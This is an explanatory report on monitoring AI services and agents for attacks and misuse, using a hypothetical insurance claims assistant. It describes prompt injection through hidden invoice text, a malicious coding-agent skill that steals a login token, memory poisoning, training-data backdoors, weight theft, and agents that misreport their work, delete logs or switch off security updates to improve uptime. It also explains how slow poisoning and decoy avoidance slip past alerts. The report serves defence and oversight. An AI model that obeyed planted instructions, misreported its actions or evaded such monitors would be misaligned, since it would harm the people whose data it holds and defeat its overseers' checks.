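# Monitoring AI services for anomalous activity across data, compute, devices, networks and identity systems

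## What is an AI service, and what does monitoring it involve?

An AI service is a model together with the application, data, accounts and machines through which people or programs use it. A bank's chat window and a programmer's coding assistant are both AI services. The organisation that runs the service often rents the model from a provider and builds the rest itself. Some services are agents, which are AI systems that use tools over several steps to take actions such as reading files, running code or sending messages.

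Monitoring such a service means collecting the records its parts produce as they work and searching them for signs that someone is attacking or misusing the service, or that an agent is acting outside its task. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) trace the practice to software teams that by 2008 were building quality checks into every stage of delivery, and to later tools for traditional machine learning. They add that those tools cover only a small part of what a more advanced AI system needs. Some failures appear only in real use, because tests before release take place in controlled settings and the same input can produce different outputs on different days.

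### One request through a claims assistant

A hypothetical insurer has a claims assistant that reads claim files, calls a hosted model (one that runs on a provider's machines and is reached over the internet) and drafts emails to claimants. When a claims handler signs in, the login system checks her password and a second factor, and records the account, time, device, network address and whether the attempt succeeded. These records make up the identity layer. Her laptop belongs to the devices layer, where security software records which programs start, which files they open and where they connect.

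The claims handler opens a claim for a damaged car and asks the assistant to write to the claimant about a missing repair invoice. Her request goes to the assistant's application, which runs on a server that the insurer rents. Records from the server form the compute layer. They cover running processes, processor and memory load and, on machines that run models, AI chip load. The application then fetches the claim file from the document store using a non-human identity, which is an account that belongs to software rather than a person. The store's log, part of the data layer, shows which documents the account read and when, but it shows that the handler asked for them only if the application passes her name along.

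Next the application sends the claim text and its instructions to the model provider. Network-layer records show the destination, the duration and the number of bytes in each direction, but encryption hides the content from ordinary network equipment. The provider keeps its own records of what happens in its data centre and sends the insurer an answer, a usage count and a bill. Here the answer is a tool call (a request by the agent to a program outside the model) to save text as a draft email. The mail system stores the draft, and the handler reads it and sends it. By then seven systems (login, laptop, server, document store, network equipment, provider and mail) have each recorded part of the request.

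### From records to alerts

Such records are called telemetry. A log is a series of dated entries, each describing one event, such as an account reading a file at 9:14. A metric is a number that a system measures at intervals, such as drafts per hour or average response time. Metrics take little storage and are easy to graph, but they don't show individual requests. A trace is the linked record of all the steps taken to serve one request. Each step is called a span and has a start, an end and an outcome. The trace of the car claim would run from the handler's question through the file read and the model call to the saved draft. An identifier that each program passes to the next would link these steps.

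To search across systems, an organisation copies their logs into a SIEM (security information and event management) system, which also runs detection rules over them. A rule for the claims assistant might fire when its account opens more than thirty claim files in ten minutes. Other detectors compare activity with a baseline, which describes what is normal for an account, machine or agent, such as opening one claim file per request and only on weekdays. When activity matches a rule or differs enough from the baseline, the system raises an alert. The security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches alerts, investigates it and contains the incident if it is real. The SOC also receives data from the security software on the handler's laptop, known as endpoint detection and response (EDR). EDR records activity and can also block a program or disconnect the laptop from the network.

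Baselines are less reliable for agents than for a payroll program that does the same thing every month. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom point out that identical prompts can lead an agent to different actions, because of randomness in the model or changes in its surroundings. Agents may also start secondary tasks or create sub-agents that the operator never sees. So an unfamiliar action by the claims assistant may indicate a break-in or only an unusual claim.

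### Why health checks miss a hijacked assistant

Operations teams already monitor their services with health checks, which are automated tests of whether a service responds, how fast, and with how many errors. A web server attaches a status code to each response, using one range of codes for success and others for failure, and a dashboard counts them. These checks work well for detecting a crashed server.

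Suppose a fraudster files a claim and attaches an invoice containing white text on a white background, instructing the assistant to look up other claimants and copy their bank details into its draft. This is prompt injection, in which text in a model's input, often inside a document or web page, makes the model follow an outsider's instructions. The assistant complies. Each file read succeeds because the assistant's account has permission to read claim files. The model call returns a success code at normal speed, and the draft saves without error. The credentials are genuine and no machine carries malware. Since the fraudster is the claimant, the draft is addressed to the right person, and a hurried handler may send it. The only sign of the attack is that a question about one car led the assistant to read forty strangers' files, which nobody will notice without comparing the request with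 the reads.

Rao and colleagues separate the two jobs for this or a similar reason. They use "operational" monitoring to mean checking whether the system gives consistent service, and "security" monitoring to mean looking for attacks and misuse. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a similar failure in a hypothetical scenario about a purchasing agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, changes contracts and approves payments. Because the attacker acts under a trusted identity, the audit logs look legitimate and the attack is detected late. Such an attack would not require unusual techniques.

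Health figures can even improve as things go wrong. In another of the agencies' examples, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might switch off security updates to avoid restarts, which would improve the uptime figures but leave the system less secure.

Performance data is still useful for security. The same agencies list degraded or unusual performance as a possible sign of compromise, and some attacks work by making a service use up computing power, memory or paid model calls. Operations staff can see these attacks on their dashboards, but they need to tell the security team. The table lists the main things that monitoring has to detect. Its last column is based on where each act would normally leave its first record, though a particular attack may show up elsewhere.

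| What monitoring must notice | In the claims assistant | Where it first shows |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen access | An outsider signs in as a handler or uses the assistant's key | Identity: a sign-in or key use from an unfamiliar place. Devices, if malware on a laptop took the password |
| Data theft through the model | Prompts or planted text draw other claimants' details into a draft | Data: reads of files that the claim in hand does not need |
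| Tampered data or weights (the numbers a model learned in training) | Someone alters the claims rules that the assistant consults | Data: a write by an account that normally only reads. For a hosted model's weights, only the provider can look |
| Hijacked computing | Someone runs their own jobs on the insurer's servers or model account | Compute: load, or a usage bill, without matching requests |
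| An agent exceeding its task | The assistant changes a payment detail when its job was to draft an email | Data: a valid account makes a change that no one requested |

Networks do not come first in any row, because their records matter most a step later, when data leaves or a hijacked machine contacts the attacker.

### What official guidance recommends

Three government documents from December 2025 to May 2026 describe what organisations should monitor and the obstacles to doing so. They contain recommendations and expert opinion but do not measure what works, so an insurer that followed every recommendation would still not know what share of attacks it would catch.

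The six-agency guidance is the most practical of them for an organisation that runs agents. The agencies sort the risks into five groups (privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, accountability) and their advice by stage, from design to operation. They list fourteen practices for operators under "Monitoring and auditing". They advise operators to monitor all of an agent's operations, including internal processes as well as inputs and outputs. Operators should also log changes of identity and privilege, record which tools the agent used and what information it retrieved, and run rules or behavioural baselines that can trigger an alert or pause the agent. The agencies also recommend flagging differences between an agent's stated intentions and its actions, and using several independent monitoring systems to check the agent's own reports against system logs.

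That last practice is probably the most valuable for the hijacked claims assistant, since an assistant under an outsider's control may misreport its work while the document store's log still lists the forty files. It helps only if the log survives. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an insider asks a software-update agent to apply a patch and also "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent has permission to do both. Two further recommendations are therefore to run agents where they cannot write to logs and to hold any request to delete logs until a person approves it.

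The agencies' monitoring list doesn't include alert thresholds or periods for keeping records. They ask for comprehensive logs but acknowledge elsewhere that agent logs are large, repetitive and loosely structured, which makes useful signals hard to extract. They also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An assistant that reads injury reports and bank details would probably not qualify, however well the insurer monitored it.

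In NIST's draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) rate the priority of each of the 106 outcomes in NIST's general cybersecurity framework for three purposes: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. A 1 means high priority, a 2 moderate and a 3 "foundational", which they stress does not mean low. They describe the ratings as subjective, based on observations in the field, subject expertise or both.

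Eleven of the outcomes concern detection. For securing AI systems, two are rated 1: monitoring outside service providers, and monitoring hardware, software and running programs together with their data. The second is rated 1 because AI can create and run its own code. Three are rated 2: monitoring networks, monitoring what staff do (including what sensitive data they paste into AI tools), and analysing suspicious events. The draft recommends tracking AI network traffic separately, so that an investigator can tell whether a person or an AI system started an activity. The other six are rated 3: monitoring the physical environment, combining information from several sources, estimating an event's scope, passing findings to the right staff, using threat intelligence, and declaring incidents.

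Two of these ratings look doubtful when applied to the claims assistant. Combining sources gets a 1 for AI-assisted defence but only a 3 for securing AI systems, with the remark that standard practice applies. Yet the hijack above can be detected only by comparing the request with the file reads. Monitoring outside providers gets a 1, but Megas and colleagues offer no AI-specific advice on it because they think the methods stay the same. Participants in NIST's own workshops were less comfortable, and one told Rao and colleagues that with third-party applications "we just don't have visibility" into what happens to the organisation's data.

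NIST's report AI 800-4, published in March 2026, describes obstacles to monitoring AI systems after deployment. It draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. In announcing the report, NIST called this monitoring "a crucial practice" for confident adoption. Workshop participants said the field lacks agreed methods, trusted standards and a vetted list of tools, and that there is often no plan for responding to an anomaly. Logs are scattered across distributed systems, and developers, hosts and providers each hold only some of the relevant information. Some staff also use AI services through personal accounts that their employer cannot see.

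An insurer that solved those problems would still face others described in the report. Logs of prompts can contain private material that the insurer has a duty to protect, and privacy law or customer contracts may stop a provider from sharing its records. Monitoring long agent tasks takes a lot of computing power and human review. Deceptive behaviour is the only barrier that Rao and colleagues list as specific to security monitoring. Some AI systems seem to act differently when someone is watching. These findings come from what participants said and what papers argued, so they are good evidence of what troubles practitioners but only weakly indicate how often each obstacle lets an attack through.

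The guidance is not final. Comments on the December 2025 draft closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST planned a fuller public draft for later that year. The project page, now headed NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, lists the status as "Reviewing Comments", which suggests that the December text is still the latest. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that an executive order told US agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence", as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains.

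In October 2026, NIST and two of the agencies behind the six-agency guidance, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), added ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break its operator's controls. Two of the ten practices in their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) concern detection. One is to monitor for unexpected activity, and the other is to validate and secure the monitors themselves. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, so they apply only marginally to a company that just buys a claims assistant. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a plan more relevant to such a company. NIST intends to study how logging must change for AI systems,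 and the results could lead it to revise its general guide to log management.

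## What should an AI service record about its own requests and actions?

The application is the only part of the claims assistant that handles a request from start to finish. If it doesn't record each step as it happens, an investigator can't recover the steps later by repeating the question, because the assistant may answer differently.

### The fields and the questions they answer

Suppose one of the forty claimants from the hijacked request complains that a stranger has her bank details. An investigator finds the email that contained them and works backwards from it.

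The time of each step shows whether the assistant opened the tampered invoice before it began reading other people's files. If it opened the invoice afterwards, the invoice can't have caused it to read them. Agent logs don't always include these times. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study in which researchers replayed existing agent logs through a rule checker and found that the logs never contained timestamps and rarely contained approvals.

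Recording the requesting user's identity shows which handler or other program started the request, whereas the document store's log usually names only the assistant's own account. Logs can also be unclear when an agent uses a person's account. In *What we learned about AI agent security by monitoring our agents*, Levine, Lejeail and Mooney warn that a log may show an engineer's token reading customer data without showing whether the engineer or an agent used it. They write from experience at Datadog, which sells monitoring software.

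An investigator can use an agent identifier and version to see which program acted, and a session identifier to group the requests of one conversation. He needs both when an attack unfolds slowly. In one experiment that Shah and Kathrotia cite, a web agent read a manipulated product page, saved the planted instructions to its memory and recalled them later on other websites. If the claims assistant keeps notes between sessions, its record also needs an identifier for each note and for the session in which it was written.

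Next he has to rule out a change in the assistant itself. The application should record the model it requested and the model that handled the request, because a provider can point a general model name at a newer version. It should also record any software that sits between the application and the model. Levine and colleagues recount that in March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a program that passes requests from applications to model providers. A list of models would not have shown which applications depended on LiteLLM.

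The system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator places before the user's text, also needs a version number. Without one, nobody could tell whether a colleague had deleted the line that restricted the assistant to one claim at a time. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises customers to track the prompt template along with the model version.

The input field should hold the exact text that the application sent to the model, which may differ from the conversation on the handler's screen. When a conversation grows too long, many agents replace older messages with a summary (compaction). In a test that Shah and Kathrotia cite, the summaries kept on average only 17% of users' constraints. A handler's instruction not to contact the claimant before Friday could therefore appear in the chat but not in the text the model received. A list of the retrieved documents shows where the hidden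 instruction came from and which other requests used the same invoice.

For each tool call, the application should record the tool's name, the arguments and the result. The arguments show whose files the assistant asked for, and the result shows whether the store returned them. Each call also needs an identifier that links the result to the request, because an attacker can write text that looks like a tool's result. In the replay study, one planted line defeated a simple check on the origin of text in most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The researchers closed this gap by accepting only results that matched a call the agent had issued.

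Policy decision records show which rule or person allowed or blocked an action. Without them, the investigator can't tell whether a control approved the forty reads or never ran. Missing approvals also cause false alarms. In the replay study, general rules caught most attack chains but flagged 29.3% of harmless runs, which Shah and Kathrotia attributed to the missing approvals and timestamps.

Token counts measure how much text the model read and wrote. A token is a word or part of a word, and providers bill by the token. If the application's totals fall short of the provider's bill, someone else may be using the insurer's key. The output shows whether the bank details reached the draft. The application should keep both the model's original draft and the version the handler sent, so that a reviewer can tell whether the model or the handler added a sentence.

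### A trace of four spans

A trace arranges these fields by step. Every span carries the identifier of the whole trace, an identifier of its own, and that of its parent, which is the span that started it. From these a viewing program can draw the request as a tree. The ordinary request about the damaged car might produce this trace:

| Span | Parent | Start and end (seconds) | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
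| 1. `invoke_agent claims-assistant` | none | 0.00–5.30 | Handler, session, agent version |
| 2. `execute_tool read_claim_file` | 1 | 0.05–0.20 | Claim number, result |
| 3. `chat model-a` | 1 | 0.25–4.90 | Model and prompt versions, input, token counts, requested tool call |
| 4. `execute_tool save_draft` | 1 | 4.95–5.20 | Draft identifier, policy decision |

Span 1 covers the whole request, so its 5.30 seconds include the other three spans. Operations staff would notice that the model call took 4.65 seconds. A security analyst would care more about the shape of the tree. If the model in the hijacked request asked for all forty files in one answer, the trace would have 45 spans: the original four, forty more file reads, and a second model call to write the draft. Each span would look normal on its own, but the tree would be far larger than handling one car claim requires.

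A trace ends at any program that doesn't pass on the identifier. The document store still logs the reads, but someone then has to match them to the request by account and time.

### OpenTelemetry's names for these fields

The span names in the table follow OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that publishes common formats and names for telemetry. With shared names, a security team can write one detection rule for several AI products. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines spans for model calls, document retrieval and tool use, and gives every attribute a requirement level. "Opt-In" attributes, which include nearly all those that hold content, stay off until the operator turns them on.

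| Field | OpenTelemetry attribute | On by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Start and end of each span | Yes |
| Requesting user | None among the model, retrieval and tool attributes | No |
| Agent and session | `gen_ai.agent.id`, `gen_ai.agent.version`, `gen_ai.conversation.id` | When available |
| Model | `gen_ai.request.model`, `gen_ai.response.model` | Yes |
| System prompt | `gen_ai.system_instructions` (the text, without a version number) | No |
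| Input and output | `gen_ai.input.messages`, `gen_ai.output.messages` | No |
| Retrieved documents | `gen_ai.data_source.id`, `gen_ai.retrieval.documents` | The source only |
| Tool call | `gen_ai.tool.name`, `gen_ai.tool.call.id`, `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`, `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | Name and identifier only |
| Policy decision | None | No |
| Token counts | `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`, `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` | Yes |

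With the default settings, the hijacked trace would contain 41 spans named `execute_tool read_claim_file` but no claim numbers. An analyst could see that something odd had happened but would need the document store's log to identify the victims. The `gen_ai.provider.name` attribute can also be wrong. Many companies' models accept requests in OpenAI's format, so the software may label a call as OpenAI's when another firm's model answered it. OpenTelemetry suggests also checking the model names and the server address.

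Operations teams often keep only a fraction of their traces to save money, which also risks losing the record of an attack. OpenTelemetry lists five attributes of a model call that should be present when the span starts because they may affect which traces are kept: operation, provider, model, server address and port. The hijacked request would have the same five values as an ordinary one, so a sampling rule based on them could not distinguish it. If a team kept a random tenth of its traces, it would have a 90% chance of losing the request.

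The names are also still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes to the generative-AI conventions in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37 replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, and version 1.40 added the retrieval span. In June 2026 OpenTelemetry moved the conventions to their own repository. They still have "Development" status, and Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, found no official release as of 21 August. OpenTelemetry tells the makers of existing recording software not to switch to the new names by default, so some products will keep emitting `gen_ai.system` until a customer changes a setting. A rule that searches only for `gen_ai.provider.name` will miss their records without raising an error.

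The present list of attributes would leave out authorisation even if it were finished. *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader*, from TinyFish's company newsletter, points out that the attributes suit a developer looking for bugs. An auditor wants to know who authorised the agent, whether policy permitted a tool call and whether a person approved it, but the conventions have no attribute for any of these. Vendors fill such gaps with their own attribute names. Splunk, which sells log-analysis software, adds `gen_ai.security.event_id` to the spans of model calls to link them to findings from a security product. A customer who changes vendor may have to rewrite the rules that depend on that attribute.

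Shah and Kathrotia tried to measure how much the gaps hinder fault detection. They built a recorder that writes an entry whenever text or authority passes between the parts of an agent, such as when the agent reads a document, summarises a conversation, writes to memory or acts. Each entry also records where each piece of text came from, how far to trust it, which approval covers an action and how often the agent has used that approval. They then ran 240 multi-step tasks and planted a fault in half of them. Their checks found 23.3% of the faulty runs using OpenTelemetry-style spans and wrongly flagged 35.0% of the harmless ones, largely because the spans contained no lasting record of approvals. The checks found 16.7% of the faulty runs using a plain log of tool calls and 98.3% using the full recorder, with no false alarms in either case.

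Those figures overstate how well the recorder works, because Shah and Kathrotia chose six kinds of fault that their own fields could expose. Their test of removing fields one group at a time is more useful. With every field in place, they could identify the exact step that caused the trouble in 98.3% of the faulty runs. Without the links from each piece of text to its source, this fell to 48.3%, the largest drop from any removal. For the claims assistant, keeping those links means recording that the instruction to read forty files came in with the invoice, and that the reads followed from it.

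### Why one source is not enough

The application can record only what its own code does. AWS describes two streams of data for customers who run generative AI on its cloud. They hold different data and are turned on separately, and AWS says most production systems need both. One is the invocation log of Bedrock, its service for renting models, which captures the raw request and response of every model call. That log would hold the invoice's hidden text and the model's request for forty files. It would not prove that the application fetched them, because the model only outputs a request for a tool call, which the application then has to run. For actions outside the application, Levine and colleagues add a third kind of evidence, the identity and cloud audit logs.

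A team monitoring agents that Datadog had built for its own staff found that application logs could contain an agent's last request to another service but not the prompt, document or tool result that had led to it. The team therefore began to record the whole path, including those inputs, and to list each agent's tools and connections. It also found AI applications that bypassed the gateway Datadog expected them to use and contacted providers such as OpenAI directly, so a record kept only at the gateway would have missed them.

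Another of their examples is a malicious "skill", a package of instructions for the coding agent Claude Code. Datadog's researchers found it in circulation and reproduced the attack in a controlled test. The skill contained commands that ran while Claude Code was still preparing the prompt. One of them fetched the user's login token for GitHub, a site where programmers store code, and sent it to an address the attacker controlled. The model then read the prompt and refused to run the skill, but the token had already been sent. A log of the model's input and output would show a successful refusal, so finding the theft would require records from the computer itself.

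Datadog sells a product for this kind of monitoring, and the article has no figures for how often the fuller record changed the outcome of an investigation. The skill attack is still good evidence, because the theft happened entirely outside the model's input and output.

### Full text, redacted text or hashes

Prompts and answers are the most revealing fields and the most dangerous to keep, because a log with copies of injury reports and bank details would be worth stealing. With OpenTelemetry, operators can record no content (the default), put the text on the spans, or store it elsewhere and put a reference on the span. The project recommends the third option for production systems with sensitive data or large volumes, because the content can then have stricter access rules than the rest of the trace. It has not yet standardized how to write the reference.

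AWS advises redaction, which means masking sensitive values before storing the records. An investigator could still read the hidden instruction in the invoice but might not learn whose account numbers went into the draft. Replacing each number with a consistent code would let the investigator match it across records without seeing it. Redaction software can also miss a sensitive value or mask one the investigator needs.

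A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, and nobody can turn the hash back into the text. If the investigator has the tampered invoice, he can compute its hash and search for every request that used the file. Without the invoice, he can't learn its contents from the hash. Short values such as claim numbers need more protection, because an attacker can hash every possible number and look for a match. For fixed identifiers, Shah and Kathrotia recommend a keyed hash, which mixes in a secret so that outsiders can't repeat the calculation. Text that someone may have to read later goes into an encrypted or access-controlled store.

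The storage each choice needs can be roughly estimated. If 500 handlers each make 20 requests a day, and the service records eight steps per request, somewhat more than in the short trace above, it records 80,000 steps a day. Shah and Kathrotia's entries, which contain hashes and pointers but no content, averaged 524 bytes. Content would take 20 kilobytes per step, assuming 5,000 tokens at four bytes each. A further assumption is that only a quarter of this text is new, because each model call repeats the system prompt and the earlier messages.

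| What the application keeps | Kilobytes per step | Per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fields, hashes and pointers | 0.5 | 40 MB | 15 GB |
| The same, with each distinct text stored once | 5.5 | 440 MB | 161 GB |
| The same, with full text on every span | 20.5 | 1.64 GB | 599 GB |

The amount of content per step is the least certain figure. If the assistant reads long medical reports, each step could plausibly contain 200 kilobytes, and storing the full text would take about 16 GB a day. Photographs of damaged cars would take more. Repetition may be higher than estimated, because system prompts alone made up 69% of all input tokens in the customer data that Levine and colleagues cite. Storing each version of the prompt once would remove most of this repetition.

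The entries in the first row take little storage under any of these assumptions. The insurer could keep them for every request for seven years in about 100 GB, less than 90 days of full text would need, so it has little reason to sample them. For the claims assistant, the middle row is probably the best choice, with the text in a separate store that few people can open. Keeping only hashes would save some space, but the investigator could not read the instruction that caused the incident.

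### The model's written reasoning

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Where the provider returns this text, the application should keep it with the output. The text may show that the model mistook the invoice's hidden sentence for an instruction from the insurer, which would lead the investigator to the right document within minutes. OpenTelemetry's `gen_ai.usage.reasoning.output_tokens` attribute records only the number of tokens used for reasoning, not their content. Wang notes that spans for an agent's steps do not expose a model's private reasoning either.

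The model's text can't serve as the record of what happened, because a hijacked model may have written it. Shah and Kathrotia, both at Google, assumed when designing their recorder that a model may misreport what it read or why it acted, so the code around the model writes every entry to a store that the agent can't change. They did not measure how often models misreport.

A model's stated reasoning can also be honest but incomplete. In the malicious skill case, the model could have explained its refusal accurately and still left out the theft, which happened before it received any text. Some influences on a model also never appear in its input. Servers that run models cache intermediate results from earlier text to save work. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests on seven families of openly available models in which an agent abandoned a line of work and deleted it from the conversation, but the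 server kept the cached results. In 25 of 63 cases, those results changed a later decision even though the deleted text was no longer in the request. A model can't cite text that is no longer in its input, so its stated reasons would omit the real cause.

An investigator should therefore treat the assistant's written reasoning as evidence to check against the spans, as the six agencies advise for an agent's own reports. The assistant may have misbehaved even if its reasoning mentions nothing suspicious.

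## How can access to prompts, documents, training data and model weights be watched?

Someone with a stolen key can read claim files directly from the document store. These reads don't appear in the application's trace, but the store's own access log can record them. Most organisations keep documents, datasets and model weights in an object store, a cloud service that stores named files and controls who may open them. Its access log can record the time, account, file name, number of bytes and network address for each read, write, listing or deletion. The large cloud providers don't log individual reads until the customer turns this on, because a busy store produces huge numbers of entries. An insurer that never turned it on would have no independent list of the forty files.

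The table applies this to each kind of data the hypothetical claims assistant handles. Another organisation would have to measure its own normal pattern.

| Data | Where to look | Normal pattern | Signals worth an alert | Innocent causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetched documents | Store's access log, retrieval log, index change record | A few files per request, all about one claim | Unrelated claimants' files in one request; one document that turns up for unrelated questions | A pile-up with forty claimants; a new claims handbook |
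| Agent memory | Log of notes written and read | A few short notes per session about a handler's preferences | A note that copies an instruction from an outside document; a note from one handler's session used in another's | A handler asked the assistant to remember a garage's billing instructions; a team shares its notes |
| Training and fine-tuning data | Store's write log, dataset version history | One scheduled job adds files, and nobody edits them afterwards | A write by a person's account; a changed hash; records from an unapproved source | A claimant had her data deleted; an engineer converted the files to another format |
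| Model weights | Store's read log, encryption-key log, server start-up log | Model servers read the whole file when they start | A read by any other account; a full read when no server is starting | A backup; an engineer testing a new server |
| Prompts and outputs | Application's text store and its access log, output scanner | Each draft contains one claimant's details | Another person's details or a password in a draft; bulk reading of old prompts | A joint policyholder; a quality review |

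### Documents and the retrieval index

The claims assistant looks up files by claim number, but many assistants search by meaning. Software splits each document into passages and converts each one into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. These lists form an index. When a user asks a question, the software converts it the same way and gives the model the passages whose lists are most similar to the question's.

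When an assistant retrieves documents from an index, the object-store log may be misleading. It records a read when the indexing software copies a document, perhaps months before anyone asks about it, and may record nothing when the assistant uses the copy. The index therefore needs a retrieval log, which lists the passages returned for each request, and a change record, which lists every document added, changed or removed, with the time, account, source and hash. If an attacker adds a false repair-cost guide on Monday and deletes it on Wednesday, an investigator who searches the index on Friday will not find it. The change record will show that the guide was there for two days, and the retrieval log will show which requests returned it. Rebuilding the whole index makes every document look new, but the hashes will match the old ones unless the text has changed.

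Access controls don't replace these records. Microsoft says that AI applications covered by Purview, its data-protection product, don't return stored data that the user has no right to see. But a claims handler is allowed to open any claim file, so this control would have let the hijacked assistant read all forty. A better rule counts the unrelated claimants in one request. It can check whether the files belong to the same accident, so that a multi-car crash doesn't trigger an alert.

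### Decoy records

A decoy is a record that looks real but no legitimate task needs, such as the file of an invented claimant. Any read of it is suspicious, so an alert on reads needs no baseline of normal activity. Backup programs, virus scanners and indexing software will also open decoys, so the security team has to exempt their accounts. Decoys cause more false alarms in an index searched by meaning than in a store searched by claim number, because a search by meaning can return a decoy for a legitimate query.

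Decoy files are best suited to detecting bulk theft, because an attacker who reads more files is more likely to open one. If a fraction *p* of the files are decoys and the attacker reads *k* files at random, the chance of opening at least one decoy is about 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With 50 decoys among 10,000 files, *p* is 0.005, and someone who copies 1,000 files has an over 99% chance of opening one. The hijacked assistant read only forty files and would have had an 18% chance. Raising this to 90% would take about 560 decoys. An attacker who already knows the victims' names can avoid decoys altogether.

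A decoy can also contain a bank account number that appears nowhere else. If the number turns up in a draft or an outgoing file, someone has used the decoy, even if no system logged the read.

### Agent memory

Notes that an agent keeps between sessions need closer attention than fetched documents, because one harmful note can affect many later requests. This happened to the web agent that saved a product page's planted instructions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend monitoring memory interactions for anomalies and keeping versions so that operators can return an agent to behaviour they know is good. For the claims assistant, this means keeping the old text of every note, the document it came from and a record of the sessions that later read it. Deleting a bad note stops further harm, but the insurer also has to check any drafts the assistant wrote while using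 it.

Handlers often ask the assistant to remember details such as a phone number from a letter, so an alert on every note it saves after reading an outside document would fire constantly. Notes that contain instructions for the assistant are rarer. A program can flag these for review, though it will sometimes flag an ordinary reminder by mistake.

### What a hash check can prove

To protect a dataset, a program computes a hash for each file and writes the names and hashes into a list called a manifest. The person who approves the dataset signs the manifest with a private key. Before training starts, another program recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest, and checks the signature with the matching public key, which need not be secret. If someone has altered even one digit in a file, its hash will no longer match. A deleted file leaves an entry with no file, and an added file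 has no entry. If an attacker changes a file and updates the manifest to match, the signature check will fail unless he also has the private key to sign the new manifest. Model servers can run the same check on weights before loading them.

A hash mismatch doesn't show whether the change was harmful. Saving a file in another format changes its hash even if every word stays the same. If the hashes match, the files are the ones someone approved, but data that was already harmful at approval will pass every later check. Hash checks can't detect copying, because reading a file doesn't change it. They also can't detect changes to the weights in a server's memory after the file has loaded.

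### How little poisoned data is enough

An attacker who gets harmful documents into a dataset before approval may need very few. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into ordinary text. Each poisoned document contained normal text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The aim was to create a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains the trigger. Here, that behaviour was writing gibberish after the phrase.

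The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. At four bytes per token, they take up about 1.7 megabytes of roughly a terabyte of text.

In fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success. Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests and scored about as well on standard tests as a model fine-tuned on clean data. An insurer that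 tested only the quality of its model's drafts would probably miss such a backdoor.

The result may not hold for every behaviour or every model. Gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and approving a fraudster's claims might take more than 250 documents. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in initial training survive the safety training that developers normally add later. In a separate test, they taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean data slowly weakened that backdoor. Many current models are also much larger than the largest they tested, which had 13 billion parameters.

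Even so, the result makes alerts based on data volume less useful. Suppose the insurer adds about 2,000 letters a week to its fine-tuning data, and the weekly number normally varies by up to 200. An attacker who slips in 25 letters a week will have added 250 after ten weeks without making any week's total unusual. An alert sensitive enough to notice 25 extra letters would give a false alarm most weeks. A percentage threshold allows more bad letters as the dataset grows. In a collection of a million letters, a 1% limit would allow 10,000 bad ones, forty times the number that worked in the experiments. An attack on a retrieval index or a claim file may need only one document, as with the fraudster's invoice.

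Alerts on the origin of data are more promising. One letter from an unapproved source or an unfamiliar account can set off an alert, however large the dataset is. If the insurer records the source of every letter, it can also remove everything from a source that later proves bad. A search for odd phrases that recur across unrelated letters might catch a crude attack, since all the poisoned documents in an experiment like this share a trigger phrase. But an attacker could choose an ordinary phrase, and Souly and colleagues did not test such a search. They say further research is needed on filtering data before training and on searching trained models for backdoors.

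### Copying model weights

Volume is much more informative for detecting theft of weights. A model with 13 billion parameters takes up about 26 gigabytes at two bytes each, and a thief needs nearly all of it. The insurer can therefore alert when any account other than a model server's reads more than a small part of the file. It should add up reads over weeks, because a thief may copy the file in pieces. Limits on outbound traffic slow the copying further. Volume is less useful for some fine-tuned models, because their changes fit in a separate file that may be less than a hundredth of the full model's size.

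A thief may also avoid the store's read log by copying a server's whole disk or giving an outside cloud account permission to open the weights. The final download may then happen where the insurer has no log, so permission changes and disk copies need their own alerts. If the store encrypts the weights, the encryption service's log provides a second record, because a program must use the key to read them. For a hosted model, the provider is responsible for all of this monitoring.

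### Scanning outputs

Data-loss prevention (DLP) software searches text and files for sensitive data before they leave a system. It can look for patterns, such as the length and check digits of an account number, or compare each value with a hashed list of real values. It can also read the sensitivity label on a file, such as "Confidential". The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend tuning DLP to the behaviour of AI agents but don't explain how.

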